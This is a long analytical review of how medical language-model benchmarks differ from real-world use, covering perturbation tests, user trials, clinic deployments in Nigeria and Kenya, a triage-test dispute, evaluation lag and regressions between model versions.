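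The content of a change matters more than its size. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) tested several small models on three datasets. Replacing medical terms with everyday language lowered their scores by zero to two points on average, while adding false information lowered them by seven or eight. At least for these models, patients' everyday vocabulary therefore seems to be a smaller problem than their mistaken beliefs.

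In *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) came closest to repeating the test on models from the second half of 2026. They tested 23 models on 8,742 medical questions and tasks, and made each model answer without reasoning first. They reordered the options in all 15 datasets and replaced the correct answer with "none of the above" in four. The table shows results for four of the more accurate models.

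| Model | Change in score after reordering (points) | Answers that changed | Change in score after replacement with "none" (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | −0.2 | 10.3% | −10.2 |
| D3-27B | +0.3 | 4.5% | −15.5 |
| Gemma4-31B | −0.6 | 6.3% | −16.4 |
| Baichuan-M3-235B | +1.4 | 16.6% | −21.0 |

Reordering the answer options barely affected the scores, so the better models' accuracy no longer depends much on the position of the right answer. Individual answers were less stable. Baichuan's score rose slightly even though its answer changed on one question in six, which would be unsettling in a tool that advises on treatment.

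Removing the correct answer still made the models much less accurate. Even on questions they had originally answered correctly, the four models recognised that no option was right only 55–73% of the time. Their losses of 10 to 21 points are smaller than the 35 points that Qwen3.5-122B lost on the Polish exam, but the questions were different, so this is weak evidence of progress. The ban on reasoning may also have worsened the results, since a model that works through the options one by one is more likely to notice that none of them fits. In the red-teaming study, the two models that resisted longest, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, both reason before they answer.

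*AusClinBench* (2026) tested ten models with gentler changes in July 2026. Most models kept a correct answer when the user challenged it in one line. When the wording of a question changed, the models gave consistent answers 67–93% of the time, but the test had only 15 questions, so that range is 10 to 14 questions.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published results for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 from the Microsoft-led tests, the Polish exams or the red-teaming study, so it is unknown whether the large drops have shrunk in the models hospitals would choose between today. Someone could test this cheaply on MedQA by replacing the correct answer with "none" in half of the 1,273 questions, adding "none" as a wrong option to the rest, and giving a sample of both to doctors.

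## How much of the gap between test and use better tests could close

A model that answered every reworded question correctly could still fail its users, because patients leave out important symptoms and don't always follow good advice. Better tests can imitate some of this, for example by using messages that patients wrote themselves. If they can imitate most of it, the case for more realistic benchmarks is stronger, but if the gap comes mostly from what people do with the advice, only studies with real users can measure it.

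### The Oxford trial

The best data on this question come from the Oxford study that Kevin Roose criticised for testing old models. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) is a randomised trial of whether chatbots helped 1,298 adults in the UK to judge a health problem.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that someone in each scenario should consider. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. The cause is a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency care.

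Participants imagined that they were the patient, chose a response and named the conditions that had influenced their choice. Naming at least one condition on the doctors' list counted as correct. The team randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and the website of Britain's National Health Service. The team also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

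| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot chose the right response about as often as the control group but were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users' answers were correct, nearly half of the control group's answers were.

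The widely quoted drop from 95% to 34% covers only naming the illness. Choosing the right response matters more for safety. The models alone averaged 56.3% on that task, and the score dropped only about 12 points when people used them, so the models' own poor judgement was a bigger problem than the conversation.

The scoring may also exaggerate the first drop, because participants named 1.33 conditions on average and a model that lists five or six has more chances to include a correct one. The participants were also not ill. Real patients might try harder, or might describe their symptoms less clearly because they are in pain or afraid.

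### What went wrong in the conversations

Information got lost at two points. The first was between the user and the model. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. All three did far better when given the full scenario. Command R+ scored lowest when tested alone and highest in conversation, although the differences in conversation are within the margin of error.

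Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person whose scenario was gallstones didn't mention where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis in 66 cases. Doctors collect that history by asking questions. Most benchmarks provide it at the start, so they don't test whether a model can collect it.

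Two participants described the haemorrhage to GPT-4o in similar words. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other got advice to seek emergency care. The Oxford team treats this as inconsistency, but only the second person had said the headache came on suddenly, an important warning sign. The first reply was still dangerous, because that person had mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The reply could have included a question about how the headache began.

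The second loss occurred between the models' suggestions and the participants' final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants wrote down, 38.7% were correct, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. One participant explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

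MedQA scores did not predict these failures. The team selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the scenarios, and the models' scores on them were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same models. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. Some conditions had as few as six questions, though, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship.

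The team also tried a more realistic test, in which GPT-4o played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of 300 conversations, which is more than halfway from the models' own score to the result with real people. But the simulation didn't show which scenarios real people would find hard. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right response either every time or never, while real people's answers varied much more. A developer who relied on this simulation to find a chatbot's weak points could easily have worked on the wrong ones.

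### Splitting the gap into parts

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, by Naveen Raman and colleagues, uses the Oxford data to estimate how much of the gap a better benchmark could capture. It treats the gap as a sum:

benchmark score − score in real use ≈ Γ₁ + Γ₂ + Γ₃

The researchers started with the models' score on the doctors' scenarios, then replaced three of the benchmark's assumptions, one after another, with something closer to real use. Each Γ is the drop in accuracy from one of these changes.

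| Who describes the case | Exchange | Who gives the final answer | Correct condition | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | One message | Model | 95% | – |
| Patients | One message | Model | 83% | 12 |
| Patients | Several messages | Model | 64% | 19 |
| Patients | Several messages | Patient | 34% | 30 |

The first two drops add up to 31 of the 61 points. A benchmark built from real patients' conversations could measure both drops. The other 30 points depend on what people do after reading the replies. By this estimate, better tests could close about half of the gap.

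Closing the gap in this sense would only lower the benchmark score from 95% to 64%. Patients would not benefit until developers used the more accurate score to improve the model.

Raman and colleagues present the split as an illustration from a single trial and don't expect the numbers to hold elsewhere. They also warn that the size of each drop depends on the order of the changes. For example, assuming that people got their right answers from the model, they ended up with the right answer in about 53% (34/64) of the conversations where the model got the condition right. If that rate stayed the same and the model were right 95% of the time in conversation, as it is with the full scenario, people would be right about 50% of the time (0.95 × 0.53).

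So perfecting the conversation alone would raise people's accuracy by about 16 points, not 31. If people instead accepted every correct suggestion in the existing conversations, their accuracy would rise by 30 points. The remaining 15 points would require both improvements. The even split therefore understates how much depends on the user's decision.

Better tests might still capture some of the last 30 points. If a chatbot names two conditions without saying which is more likely, and the user writes down only one, the user will miss a good suggestion about half the time. A benchmark could check whether replies make the likeliest condition clear. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that there is no sharp line between what conversations can show and what requires data on outcomes.

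Raman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Paul Hager and others in which models that did well on licensing exams did up to 15% worse when they had to diagnose patients from a database of real hospital records. Users played no part in this gap because the models worked alone, so a benchmark could measure all of it, as Hager's test did.

### Benchmark cards and staged evaluation

To make such gaps visible in advance, Raman and colleagues propose BenchmarkCards, short documents that list a benchmark's assumptions. The benchmark's makers fill in a card once. A hospital then checks each answer against the way it plans to use the model. This is a shortened version of their example, which compares the Oxford team's test of the models alone with a chatbot for patients:

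| Question | The benchmark | A chatbot for patients |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the examples? | Physicians | Patients write their own messages |
| Do they contain all the necessary information? | Yes | Patients may leave things out |
| How many messages are there? | One | Several |
| Does the model make the final decision? | Yes | No, the patient does |
| What does the score measure? | The model's accuracy | The real result also depends on what patients do |

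The card is the start of what Raman and colleagues call staged evaluation. The hospital first chooses the benchmarks that best match its plans. It then collects a sample of real conversations and measures how much the model's accuracy falls. If the drop is large, the developer improves the model before the evaluation continues. Next, the hospital ranks its assumptions about outcomes, such as whether patients will follow the advice, and looks for published evidence on them. It runs behavioural studies or randomised trials only for important assumptions that nobody has tested. Raman and colleagues also want a public database of such studies, so that hospitals don't repeat each other's work.

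They answer the objection that staged evaluation would cost too much by arguing that the early stages need only a few samples. Small samples are enough to find large problems. With 100 conversations, a hospital could estimate an accuracy of 64% to within about nine points, which is precise enough to rule out 95%. But telling 64% accuracy from 60% would take about 2,300 conversations with each product. Staged evaluation is therefore much better for showing that a saturated score is misleading than for choosing between leading models.

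Nobody has yet shown that BenchmarkCards change what hospitals do. A card also can't show how much each assumption matters; Raman and colleagues needed the real conversations from the Oxford trial to find that out.

### Health workers in Nigeria

Models do well in African tests on written cases, but results from working clinics have been less encouraging, even though clinicians might be expected to give a model better information than patients do and to be better at rejecting bad advice. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a Kenyan study, cites a written test in Rwanda in which leading models scored 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than local clinicians on a five-point scale.

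Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, studied 660 patient visits at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker with a three-year diploma examined each patient, wrote a care plan and revised it after reading a language model's feedback. A physician then examined and treated the same patient. Later, the physician compared the worker's two plans without knowing which was which. In the first weeks, a software error revealed which plan came first, so the team used only 491 visits for this comparison.

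The team also had three academic physicians rate a sample of the plans from the written notes, and checked the plans against laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary tract infections.

The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and overwhelmingly said the feedback helped. The academic physicians also preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The feedback led workers to drop some malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to order more tests for anaemia and urinary tract infections that came back negative. The feedback did not significantly increase the number of cases they found.

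When benchmarks judge written answers against physicians' criteria, as HealthBench does, a plan may score higher for being more thorough and better written even if it doesn't suit the patient any better. Someone who reads only the notes can't tell what the health worker failed to notice or record.

When the team filled in the missing information with the symptoms that the physician had recorded, the model's feedback improved, but only enough to close a small fraction of the difference between the health workers' plans and the physicians'. The model's recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's as towards it. The workers followed about a third of all recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

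The physicians' plans were not always right, but the laboratory results don't depend on the physicians' opinions. The workers also knew their own plans would not affect anyone's treatment, and they would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a physician.

### Clinicians in Kenya

The study in 16 Kenyan clinics, in which GPT-4o's advice nearly always agreed with local guidelines, found a similar problem. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewed 1,469 visits in which a clinician had pressed a button to ask for advice. In 917 of them (62%), the clinician changed nothing in response. Many of the original plans were fine, but reviewers thought the clinician had missed useful safety advice in 362 of the 917.

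More worryingly, clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. This may be because the harmful advice was often easier to follow, rather than because they preferred it. When the team checked the advice that reviewers had considered most dangerous, they found that the model had usually left something out or endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes. A clinician can "follow" advice like that by doing nothing, whereas following beneficial advice usually means changing the plan.

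If this explains much of the difference, part of the problem is that the model overlooks clinicians' mistakes. A benchmark could test for that by giving models care plans with deliberate errors, but it could not show how to persuade clinicians to act on the 362 useful warnings they ignored.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), by staff of OpenAI and Penda Health, which owns the clinics, calls the difference between what models can do and what clinics get from them the "model-implementation gap". It describes this gap, rather than the quality of the models, as the main bottleneck in health AI. Penda redesigned the tool to check notes automatically and mark problems in green, yellow or red.

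*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomised trial of the new version with about 9,300 patients. In a review of 1,000 red alerts, clinicians had at least partly followed the advice in 77% of cases. That figure isn't directly comparable with the first study's, which wasn't limited to serious warnings, but it suggests that a better design can make clinicians pay more attention. Reviewers also rated the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians with the tool more highly than those of clinicians without it.

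Patients' results did not clearly improve, so, as in Nigeria, better notes were not good evidence of better health. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the results were compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The tool may have a modest benefit that the trial was too small to confirm.

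### The ChatGPT Health dispute

Tests can also make a product look worse than it is. In February 2026, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, in *Nature Medicine*. They gave it 60 written cases in 16 variants each and compared its advice with that of three physicians. According to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough (under-triage) in 52% of emergencies. It also recommended overly urgent care in 65% of non-urgent cases.

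Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* reports that ChatGPT Health did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes, but told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

A member of OpenAI's health team objected that the test made the model choose a letter after a single message and barred it from asking follow-up questions. In the reply, which Kucharski quotes, OpenAI also said that the missed emergencies came from only two clinical scenarios, with about 85% from one of them. When the company reran the test and let the model respond naturally, the model asked for more information in over 80% of the apparently concerning cases.

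Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined these objections in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, a preprint from Macquarie University in Australia. The released data confirm that the evidence behind the headline was narrow. The 52% is 33 misses in 64 responses, all to variants of four cases, two about asthma and two about ketoacidosis, with and without measurements such as laboratory results. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses.

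The Macquarie team then gave the 60 original cases to six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They could not test ChatGPT Health itself because it was unavailable in their region. They varied the wording of the cases and the form of the answers.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy on all 60 cases | Under-triage in the four emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
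| Original | Letter, under the original rules | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

In an earlier version of its preprint, based on 17 cases of its own, the Macquarie team had suggested that natural conversation would fix the problem. On one of those cases, an asthma attack, three models chose emergency care in 0–24% of runs when they had to answer with a letter, and in every run when they could answer freely. With the original study's cases, free text raised the under-triage rate, so the team withdrew the general claim.

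The 50% figure overstates how dangerous the free-text answers were. For the ketoacidosis case without measurements, a typical reply told the patient to check glucose and ketone levels immediately, see a doctor that day, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or could not be checked. The language models that graded the replies had instructions to score only the main recommendation, so they often recorded such advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". Across all 60 cases, 60% of the free-text replies gave advice that depended on information the patient had yet to provide.

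A physician on the team reviewed a small sample of replies, selected to include difficult ones, and judged 20 of 23 safe. The physician also doubted that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, needed to go to the emergency department, so some of the apparent failures may be disagreements about the answer key.

Tests can therefore overstate or understate how well a model performs in use. A test that gives complete case descriptions doesn't show how badly a model handles incomplete ones, while requiring a single-letter answer or using a crude grading rule can make sensible advice look like a failure. That supports OpenAI's objection to the 52% figure, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe.

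*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* reports that in the original study, ChatGPT Health's advice on borderline cases shifted significantly, mostly towards less urgent care, when a friend or relative in the case played down the symptoms. The format was the same whether or not someone played down the symptoms, so the format alone can't explain the shift.

OpenAI's argument about follow-up questions also depends on patients answering them correctly. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test with the patient's answers fixed in advance, so that models can ask questions and all get the same facts. This would be a clear improvement on both formats. The Oxford results suggest that the answers should come from real people, since GPT-4o was a poor substitute for them. Even then, the test would not cover patients who stop after reading the first reply.

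### What newer models might change

None of the models in the Oxford, Nigerian and Kenyan studies was newer than May 2025. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether users would benefit. Repeating their trial would be fairly cheap. They paid each participant £2.25, about £2,900 in total, and collected the data in less than eight weeks. The scenarios are now public, so a new trial would need different ones to rule out contamination.

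Newer models still misjudge how urgent a case is when they work alone. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested GPT-5.5 and two other models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes recommended care that was not urgent enough, particularly in acute and high-risk cases. Ordinary benchmarks can measure this weakness without users.

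A newer model might also ask better questions and so miss less of what people need to tell it. But if people still used only 53% of its correct suggestions, even a model that always got all the relevant information would leave them right about half the time, roughly as often as the Oxford control group was without a chatbot. To do much better, a model would also have to make its best suggestion clear enough for people to recognise and use.

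## Whether evidence about one model version holds for the next

When a hospital runs a trial of a chatbot, the developer may replace the model before the results arrive. The trial's value then depends on how well its results apply to the new version. A version that is better on average can still fail at things the old one did well, and researchers rarely repeat a study to check.

### How old the tested models are

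Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, searched PubMed and found 11,628 records about generative language models from January 2023 to June 2026. About half named a model with a known release date. For these, the average evaluation lag, which is how old a study's newest model was when the study came out, rose from 1.33 quarters (four months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (18 months) in the spring of 2026.

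Some of this rise was unavoidable, because a model that is no longer updated gets three months older every quarter. The team estimated that the lag would have reached 10.92 quarters if researchers had kept studying the same mix of model families as in 2023. Researchers did move to newer models, but this offset only 56% of the drift.

Two other counts gave similar results. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,343 medical papers by Kim, Landman and Sundaram. The newest model in each paper was a median of 14.2 months old at publication, and 94% of the papers were published after a newer release was available. The median model age was the same in Gabashvili's own sample of 1,426 health-related publications.

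Age is a crude measure of how far a model trails the best available, since a small model can be weak on the day it comes out. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) therefore measures the gap in capability, using an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmark scores and sets GPT-5 at 150. Across 12,668 papers from medicine and other fields, the median paper's best model was 10.45 points below the best model available at the time of testing, and the gap grew by about four points a year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, by comparison, are 7.9 points apart.

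The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't give the date of testing. Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. When they assumed a full year instead, the median gap shrank to 3.83 points. It was 3.52 points in the 746 papers that do state a date. The typical paper therefore tested a model behind the frontier, but perhaps not very far behind.

They also stress that they don't know whether any particular result would change with a newer model. The direct way to find out is to repeat old studies and count how many conclusions hold. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, examined 40 recent papers and reports on generative AI and found only three that had clearly rerun any of their tests on a successor model. He chose the 40 by hand to cover many topics, so the share across all such work could be quite different.

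### Where the delay arises

Most of the delay between a model's release and an article's publication comes before the article reaches the journal that publishes it. Gabashvili found usable submission dates for 545 journal articles. The newest model in each article was a median of 299 days old at submission, and publication took a median of another 137 days.

For 494 of these articles, the developer had released a successor to the tested model by the day of publication. For 398 of them (80.6%), the successor was already out when the journal received the manuscript, so faster peer review could have gotten only the other 96 published before the successor's release. Among all the articles with a known successor, 92% appeared after its release, and 74% would have even if journals had published every article on the day it arrived.

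The 299 days between the model's release and the submission include choosing a model, running the study, writing it up, and any rejections by other journals, so some of that time is peer review. Preprints don't wait for peer review, yet the newest model in each was a median of 218 days old at posting. This suggests that much of the delay comes from the research itself or from starting with an older model.

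There is no clear evidence that human graders are the cause. The median age was 315 days in studies that relied on human judgement and 261 days in those with automated scoring, but this difference could be due to chance. Gabashvili could classify only 40% of the studies in this comparison, though, so a real difference might have gone undetected.

### Whether trials are slow or start with old models

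Randomised trials have a particularly long lag. In the PubMed records, the median trial named a model that was 21 months old, compared with three months for the median preprint. The lag will be hard to fix if it exists because trials take a long time, but if researchers start with old models, they could choose newer ones.

To separate the two explanations, Bin Tareaf and colleagues divided model families into those with a release since the start of 2024 and those without one, which they call discontinued. They reasoned that if trials were inherently slow, they should lag behind other studies even when both used a current family. But the lag for the 22 trials that named a current family differed from that of other studies by only 0.02 quarters, or about two days. Trials differed more in which models they tested. Of the 58 that named a model, 36 (62%) had tested only discontinued families,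 compared with 16% of preprints. The team concludes that the problem is mainly the choice of model, which researchers can change.

This conclusion is weaker than it looks, both because 22 trials is a small number, as the team acknowledges, and because of how the team identified model versions. When a study named GPT-4, the team assigned it the newest GPT-4 release available at publication. A trial that spent 18 months on an early version of GPT-4 would therefore appear up to date. Within current model families, this method hides much of the delay the comparison is meant to detect.

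The 62% figure also combines studies that chose an old model with studies whose model became outdated before publication. A trial that began in 2023 with GPT-3.5, a reasonable choice then, and appeared in 2025 counts as a test of a discontinued family. The team also treated GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT as one family, so an abstract that mentions only "ChatGPT" counts as old even if the product was already running a newer model. Gringras and Salahshoor had the same difficulty, and their median gap fell from 10.45 points to 9.01 when they matched the name "ChatGPT" to the model behind it at the time.

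Trial registries could help settle the question because they record when each trial began. Researchers could use those dates to compare how old each model was at the start with how long the trial took. Until someone does, it is reasonable to think both causes matter.

### How a better average can hide new failures

Suppose a hospital tests two versions of a model on the same 1,000 cases. The old version fails 60 and the new one fails 40, but the old version had answered 15 of those 40 correctly. Both versions fail the other 25, so the new version has corrected 35 of the old version's errors and introduced 15 new ones.

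Only the 50 cases where the versions differ help to compare them. If the versions were equally good, each of these cases would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 35 to 15 would then happen only about 0.7% of the time. This is McNemar's test, and its usual approximation is

χ² = (35 − 15)² / (35 + 15) = 8

which is well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The hospital can be confident that the new version makes fewer errors overall.

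It could not have learned about the 15 new errors from the totals. Cacioli's *Beyond the Mean* (2026) points out that the same average improvement can come from very different changes in individual answers. In all three rows below, failures fall from 60 to 40.

| Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Cases both versions fail | Chance of so uneven a split if the versions were equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
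| 20 | 0 | 40 | 0.0002% |
| 35 | 15 | 25 | 0.7% |
| 60 | 40 | 0 | 5.7% |

The first update is clearly safe, at least on these cases, for anyone who relied on the old version. The third fixes every error the old version made, but for each one it may introduce a new error elsewhere.

New errors matter most to people who have learned when to trust the old version. Suppose clinicians know which kinds of cases the old version gets wrong. They check its advice carefully on those cases and catch 80% of the errors, but they catch only 10% of errors on cases where it has always been reliable. With the old version, 12 of the 60 errors reach patients. The new version makes a third fewer errors, but 5 of the 25 familiar ones and 13 or 14 of the 15 new ones reach patients. That is 18 or 19 in total, about 50% more than before.

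This will happen only if users are good at spotting the familiar errors. If they caught fewer than about 61% of those, the update would still help. The members of the public in the Oxford trial and the health workers in Nigeria were hardly better than chance at identifying good advice, so users like them would probably benefit from any model with fewer errors, but an experienced radiologist who has used the same tool every day for two years might not. The harm should also shrink as users learn the new version's weaknesses, if someone tells them the model has changed.

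Saturated benchmarks make such changes easy to miss. The nearly identical scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on HealthBench Consensus, for example, could hide many improvements and new failures that cancelled each other out.

### Regressions in real updates

When a new version gets something wrong that the old one got right, researchers call it a regression or a "negative flip". *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examines regressions in six updates of small open models. Every update raised average accuracy, by 4 to 29 percentage points, but also introduced new errors. For example, when asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. On one programming test, each of the five main updates failed at least 8% of the problems that the previous version had solved,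 although the previous version had solved at most 125 problems in each case.

Those models are much weaker than the ones hospitals would buy, but a newer commercial model shows the same pattern. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was better overall than its 3.1 predecessor at judging whether search results were relevant, but misjudged 5.7% of the results that the predecessor had judged correctly.

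The clearest medical example is *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* (Moëll, Farestam and Beskow, 2025), which tested two versions of Claude 3.5, labelled July and October.

| Test | Questions | July version | October version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated research questions (yes, no or maybe) | 1,000 | 33.1% | 50.3% |
| Swedish medical exam | 535 | 83.7% | 86.0% |
| Emergency medicine | 464 | 94.6% | 90.7% |
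| General medicine | 666 | 96.0% | 93.1% |
| Overall score | 2,665 | 69.7 | 75.2 |

The update raised the model's overall score, but its errors increased from 25 to 43 in emergency medicine and from 27 to 46 in general medicine. If the two versions were equally good, a difference that large would occur by chance roughly 2% of the time on each test. Nearly all of the overall gain came from the translated questions, which the team considers the least reliable part of the benchmark because models can raise their scores by favouring "yes".

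A change in style, rather than a loss of medical knowledge, could have lowered the October version's score, because the team counted a reply as wrong if it departed from the required format, for example by leaving out the letter of the chosen option. Such a change would matter much less to a doctor who reads the replies than to a hospital whose software processes them.

### Models that change under one name

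Both versions were called Claude 3.5. A study that gave only that name could have tested either one, and its readers would not know whether the results applied to the version they were using.

The same problem affects reviews that combine many studies. Johnson, Leung and Chan's review of language models in mental health care was criticized for pooling results under labels such as "GPT-4", which cover several versions. In *Authors' Reply* (2026), they agree that the pooled figures describe an average of closely related models, not the performance of any single one. The results varied widely between studies, but prompts, patients and tasks differed too, so the researchers can't tell how much of the variation came from the versions.

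A precise product name may not identify the model that answered. Iacono notes that Anthropic reported sending some requests for Claude Fable 5 to another model, Opus 4.8, when those requests triggered its safeguards. A test that included such requests would have measured a mixture of the two models.

Estimates of how often studies report the model version depend on what is counted. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that half of the 58 randomised trials gave no version, access date or similar detail, a higher share than for any other kind of original study. But they searched only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed many trials that give the version in the methods section. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit of 159 medical studies in leading journals, in which 97% reported the model version but only 51% reported the date of testing. In their own, broader sample, 28% of the medical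 papers with readable full texts gave that date. Iacono applied the strictest standard and found that 7 of 40 records identified the exact build that produced the answers.

Most studies identify roughly which model they tested, but often without enough detail for someone to repeat the test. When a commercial model changes without a new name, the test date may be the only clue to which version was used. Reporting that date takes little effort, and journals could require it.

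Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested. Iacono recommends reporting what a named model achieved on a given date, so that readers don't take a 2024 result from GPT-4o as a permanent fact about language models.

### Freezing the version

A hospital can avoid new errors by keeping the old version. In the example of the 1,000 cases, it would avoid the 15 new errors but still have the 35 that the update corrects. Keeping the old version is therefore most useful for gaining time to test the new one.

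The developer of a commercial model decides how long an old version stays available. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers can keep the same version indefinitely, but it may have to accept weaker performance. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 open models with 20 commercial ones on 1,173 reports from three Chinese hospitals. The two groups did not differ significantly on four of seven tasks, but the open models did worse on the other three. One of those three was assigning a standard category of cancer suspicion from several kinds of scan, where the open models averaged 61% and the commercial models 72%. A hospital would choose one model, so the difference it sees could be smaller or larger than the one between these averages.

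Developers could also keep the old version as a backup. Sheng and Lu tried to predict which answers an update had made worse, so that the system could send those questions to the old version. No single warning sign worked for every task and update. Sending the riskiest 10% of questions back produced a clear net gain in only one of the three examples they discuss, because the old version got some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly.

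### Rerunning a fixed local test

Moëll and colleagues expect hospitals will need to benchmark a model before they update it. The ultrasound study is a good template for this. Its reports came from the hospitals' internal systems, so they are unlikely to be in any model's training data. The team gave the same cases to models released between December 2024 and April 2026, and the hospitals could give them to the next version as well.

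Testing both versions on the same cases also reduces the number of cases needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement in the earlier example, a hospital would need about 980 shared cases, compared with about 1,860 for each version if it used separate samples. The two versions would disagree on only about 50 of the shared cases, which clinicians could review in about eight hours at ten minutes each.

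Some of the apparent regressions will be random, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If a model gets each of 100 borderline cases right half the time, running the same version twice would turn an average of 25 correct answers into wrong ones. To separate this noise from real change, Cacioli borrows the Reliable Change Index from clinical psychology, which therapists use to judge whether a patient has really improved. The tester runs each case several times on both versions and divides the change by its standard error. A result above 1.96 counts as a reliable change.

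As a simplified example of this calculation, suppose the old version gets a case right in nine of ten runs. If the new version gets it right in four of ten, the change is 0.5 and its standard error is about 0.18, so the ratio is 2.8 and the decline is probably real. If the new version gets it right in seven, the ratio is only 1.2, and the decline could be chance. Cheng and colleagues ran every case once, so they can't distinguish a real decline from chance in this way.

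Iacono suggests choosing a small "sentinel" set in advance and rerunning only that set whenever a new version arrives. The set would contain difficult cases, borderline cases and cases where an error would be dangerous. Iacono acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that such a set predicts the result of a full rerun. It could also miss regressions on easy cases. In Sheng and Lu's experiments, most new errors on multiple-choice questions occurred where the old model had been unsure, but this pattern was weaker in mathematics and weaker still in programming. A sentinel set should therefore also include some randomly chosen routine cases.

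Even a large local test can miss rare new dangers. If none appears in 1,000 cases, the true rate could be as high as about three in 1,000, the 95% upper bound given by the 3/n rule. A hospital still needs a trial to learn whether patients are better off.

### Trials with a replaceable model

Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest treating the model as a replaceable component of a trial instead of the thing being tested. They don't work out a design, but a protocol could fix the product's purpose, its users, the outcome to measure and the rule for updates, such as requiring a new version to pass the hospital's local test first. Researchers would then randomly assign clinics to use the product or go without it, and replace the model whenever a new version qualified.

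Random assignment would keep the comparison fair through each update, because clinics with and without the product would be working during the same weeks. The result would also be more useful to a hospital that plans to keep updating, since it would show the effect of a regularly updated product. Drug researchers already run platform trials, which add and drop treatments under a single protocol.

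The main risk of averaging results across model versions is that the average could hide a harmful version. Suppose a trial uses three versions for equal periods. The first two each prevent 10 errors per 1,000 cases, and the third causes 5. On average the product prevents 5 errors per 1,000 cases, so the trial could show a benefit even though the version now in use is harmful.

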